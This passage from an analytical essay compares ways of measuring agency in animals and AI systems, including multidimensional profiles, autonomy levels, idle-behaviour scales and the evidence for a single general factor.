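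The choice of dimensions matters as much as the weights. If we drop self-maintenance, the program ranks higher than the bacterium because it scores at least as high on every remaining dimension. Adding dimensions tends to leave more pairs unranked. If two systems' scores on n dimensions were independent and never tied, the chance that one system would score higher on all of them would be 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. That is 50% for two dimensions, about 6% for five and less than 1% for eight.

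Published lists of the dimensions of agency differ in length and content. Dung lists five, *Agency from a causal perspective* lists eight, and *Agency in humans and AI* lists seven, including learning and the ability to represent one's surroundings. This last paper gives two examples of agents with a low profile across its dimensions. A sponge larva, which has only a precursor of a nervous system, swims toward light and finds a place to settle on a reef, while a robotic vacuum cleaner learns a map of a room. The paper also suggests that agents might form clusters in the space of profiles that might correspond to types of agent. There could then be something like differences in kind, since wide gaps could separate the clusters even if every dimension were continuous.

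### Profiles of artificial agents

Researchers who study AI systems have begun to put numbers into such profiles. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rated four systems on scales from 0 to 5:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
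| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

By Dung's rule, Claude has more agency than ChatGPT or AlphaGo, and the car has more than AlphaGo. The other three pairs can't be ranked. The car, for example, is more autonomous than Claude and acts directly on the physical world, but Claude can handle more kinds of task.

These ratings are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's judgments, not test results. Their efficacy scale also depends partly on how much an environment matters to people, so a system that acts only in a simulation can never score above 3. This suits their purpose of helping regulators, but it gives AlphaGo a 1 although AlphaGo plays Go better than any human.

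In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) objects that profiles don't show what type of agency a system has, such as moral or legal agency. A company can sign a contract in its own name, while a newborn has legal rights but can't make contracts. The company's ability to make contracts depends on a status the law grants it, which a score for planning or autonomy would not show.

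Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, use three separate hierarchies. One concerns how a system generates actions, from reacting to its latest input to using flexible knowledge. Another concerns its model of outcomes, from noticing correlations, through predicting the effects of its own actions, to imagining what would have happened if it had acted differently. The last concerns how it adapts, from adjusting to its present context, through changing its own parameters, to reflecting on how it learns. They place five examples on these hierarchies:

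| System | Generating actions | Modelling outcomes | Adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Reactive | None | None |
| Large language model | Keeps track of its state | Correlations | To context |
| Driverless car | Keeps track of its state | Effects of actions | To context |
| Robotic gripper | Keeps track of its state | Effects of actions | By changing parameters |
| Human | Flexible knowledge | Imagined alternatives | By reflecting |

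Each system in this table is at least as high as the one above it in every column, so the three hierarchies happen to give a single ranking. But that ranking puts a gripper that only picks things up above a car that can drive across a city, because none of the hierarchies measures the range of things a system can do. The placements are also conceptual, since Miehling and colleagues did not test any of the five systems. The language models they describe are those of 2025. They mean to measure agency only in choosing means to a given goal, and they exclude the thermostat altogether because it can't adapt if the effects of its actions change.

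### Acting without a prompt

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) measures only how far an AI system directs its own behaviour. Presgraves scores each system from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including social agency, creative agency and goal formation, once for what it does while someone is using it and once for what it does while idle. To score 4 or more when idle, a system must pass the Idle-Gap Test, in which the tester removes every prompt, schedule and outside event and checks whether the system still does something that comes from its own internal state.

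Presgraves averaged the seven scores for each of six systems. These are three of the results:

| System | Average in use | Average when idle |
|---|---|---|
| Airi, a companion program | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Claude Code, a programming agent | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| ChatGPT | 1.57 | 0.86 |

Claude Code has a higher average score than ChatGPT when somebody is using them, but a lower one when nobody is. Presgraves refuses to combine the two averages into one figure. He also admits that even the separate averages assume all the dimensions matter equally and the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4, and nobody has established either assumption.

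The evidence for the scores is weak, for reasons Presgraves discloses. He rated every system himself, and he built Airi, which ranked first. He had observed Airi for about eleven months, but rated the other systems mostly from public documentation. Airi's high scores when idle also depend on not counting its internal timer as a schedule. He argues that the timer only allocates computing time and doesn't determine what the program does with it, but says that a rater who disagreed would cap the affected scores at 2.

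Presgraves's scale is closest to Dung's dimension of autonomy. A system ranks higher on it if its activity continues without outside prompting, and Babcock and McShea gave the aimless bacterium more agency than the one swimming toward food for the same reason. A system that can finish a week's work when asked, but never acts unasked, would be minimally agentic in Presgraves's sense. It might still be very agentic on the broad definition, because it could be very good at steering what happens toward an end.

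### Autonomy as a design choice

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish autonomy from agency more sharply. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and autonomy as how far developers have designed a system to work without its user. A program that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision therefore has less agency and more autonomy than one that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback.

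Feng and colleagues define their five levels by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator, who makes the plans and calls on the agent for help. The next three roles are collaborator, who shares the work; consultant, who gives advice; and approver, who helps only when the agent gets stuck or needs permission. At the highest level, the user is an observer, who can only switch the agent off. Feng and colleagues describe how an agent with the same model and tools could handle one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, at all five levels. Developers could move it from one level to another without making it any better at research.

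Feng and colleagues also propose certificates that would state the highest level at which an agent is permitted to operate. If a regulator lowered an agent's certified level from 4 to 3, its developers would have to make it consult its user more, but the agent would keep all its abilities.

To find out an agent's actual level, they suggest giving it tasks with no help and then increasing the user's involvement until it reaches a chosen success rate. If the target is 80%, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time alone, 75% with approvals and 85% with advice would count as level 3. They have not run this test, and it may measure skill, which they had set out to separate from autonomy. A more skilled agent could reach the target alone and count as level 5, even if both agents had the same instructions about when to ask for help.

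### Measuring within a domain

Many measures exist for particular abilities. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, collected metrics and benchmarks for five dimensions of "agenticness": interacting with an environment, learning, autonomy, pursuing goals and staying coherent over time. They surveyed other people's methods and didn't test any systems. For a robot that reaches its destination, one navigation score is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path it took. A robot that walks 15 metres to a kitchen 10 metres away scores 0.67. A measure of tool use gives a program +1 for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool.

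Both of these measure how well a system does something. Neither measures agency by itself, and there is no obvious way to add them. Lassiter and Bent also find that many measures apply only to some systems, and that scales of generality refer to "mastery" of a task without defining "mastery".

In *Agency in the Age of AI*, Swarup (2025) argues that a theory of agency has to be quantitative but doesn't need to reduce agency to one number, because it makes no sense to compare agency across domains. Whether a doctor has more agency than a lawyer depends on whether the problem is medical or legal. He wants numbers so that we can tell when a person's agency has grown or shrunk. An adversary could reduce it by blocking her actions, interfering with her planning, giving her false beliefs, or leaving her only bad options.

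Suppose the doctor usually chooses the right treatment for 90% of her patients. Someone then fills her medical database with false studies, and her success rate falls to 60%. We can measure the loss without knowing how she compares with a lawyer. Practical questions often require only this kind of comparison, between the same agent's performance under different conditions.

But Swarup's argument doesn't rule out every comparison across domains. A woman as good at medicine as the doctor and as good at law as the lawyer would have more agency than either, other things being equal, because she would at least match them in both domains. The doctor and the lawyer are hard to rank for the same reason as the bacterium and the chess program. The adult's ranking above the chess program is also less secure than it looked. She scored 9 for lookahead because she can plan years ahead in many areas of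 life, but the program would beat her if we considered only chess.

### The case for a single number

A defender of a single scale can reply that the dimensions might rise together. Big people tend to have both longer hands and longer feet, so a single index of body size predicts each length fairly well. If systems that plan further ahead also tend to model themselves better and have more options, one number could summarize most profiles without losing much information. Pairs like the bacterium and the chess program would then be unusual.

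How much the number would capture depends on how strongly the dimensions are correlated. If we standardize k measures so that each varies equally, and every pair has the same positive correlation r, the best single index captures this share of the variation:

(1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k.

For five dimensions, the share is 84% if r = 0.8 but 36% if r = 0.2. If the dimensions were uncorrelated, the share would be 20%, the same as any single dimension would capture alone.

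Psychologists have long found that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. A single component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human scores, according to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, and for even more among language models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, including some that imitate paid professional work. The average correlation was 0.79, and one component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models.

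Even these figures warrant caution. Newer models tend to be better at everything, and release date alone explains about half of the variation in Zhu's leading factor. When Zhu tried to predict each model's score on a benchmark from its scores on the others, three factors did better than one with the best-fitting methods, but one did better than three with another family of methods. In Krakauer's data, the share of variation explained by one component fell from 92% to 64% when models that specialize in reasoning arrived, but these figures come from only eight and four models, respectively.

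Krakauer also distinguishes an index that summarizes correlated abilities from a single capacity that causes them. An index of body size can be useful even though the body has no "size organ" that makes hands and feet grow. Similarly, a general factor in agency could help us predict what a system will do without showing that agency is a single capacity.

More importantly, these benchmarks measure capability. A model could do well on all twelve and still never act without a prompt, and none of the tests measures whether it maintains itself. To find out whether dimensions of agency rise together, researchers would have to score many different systems, including animals, simple devices and programs. Different raters should score each dimension, so that a good impression of a system on one dimension doesn't influence its score on another. We could then see whether a single number predicts a system's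 score on a dimension that wasn't used to calculate it. No data set of this kind seems to exist.

The scores from Presgraves come closest to a single ranking. For behaviour in use, Dung's rule ranks or ties 13 of the 15 pairs of systems, leaving only Claude Code's comparisons with ChatGPT and Siri, Apple's assistant, unresolved. We would expect far less agreement if the seven dimensions were unrelated. But coarse scores produce many ties, which make it easier for one system to score at least as high as another on every dimension. A single rater's overall impression of each system may also have affected all seven scores.

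The answer would also depend on which systems the researchers included. In the illustrative scores above, the correlation between self-maintenance and lookahead is 0.12, but it rises to 0.59 if we leave out the chess program. An animal has to stay alive to plan, so among animals a lot of lookahead always comes with some self-maintenance. Engineers can build one without the other, so a scale that worked reasonably well for animals could fail when we added machines.
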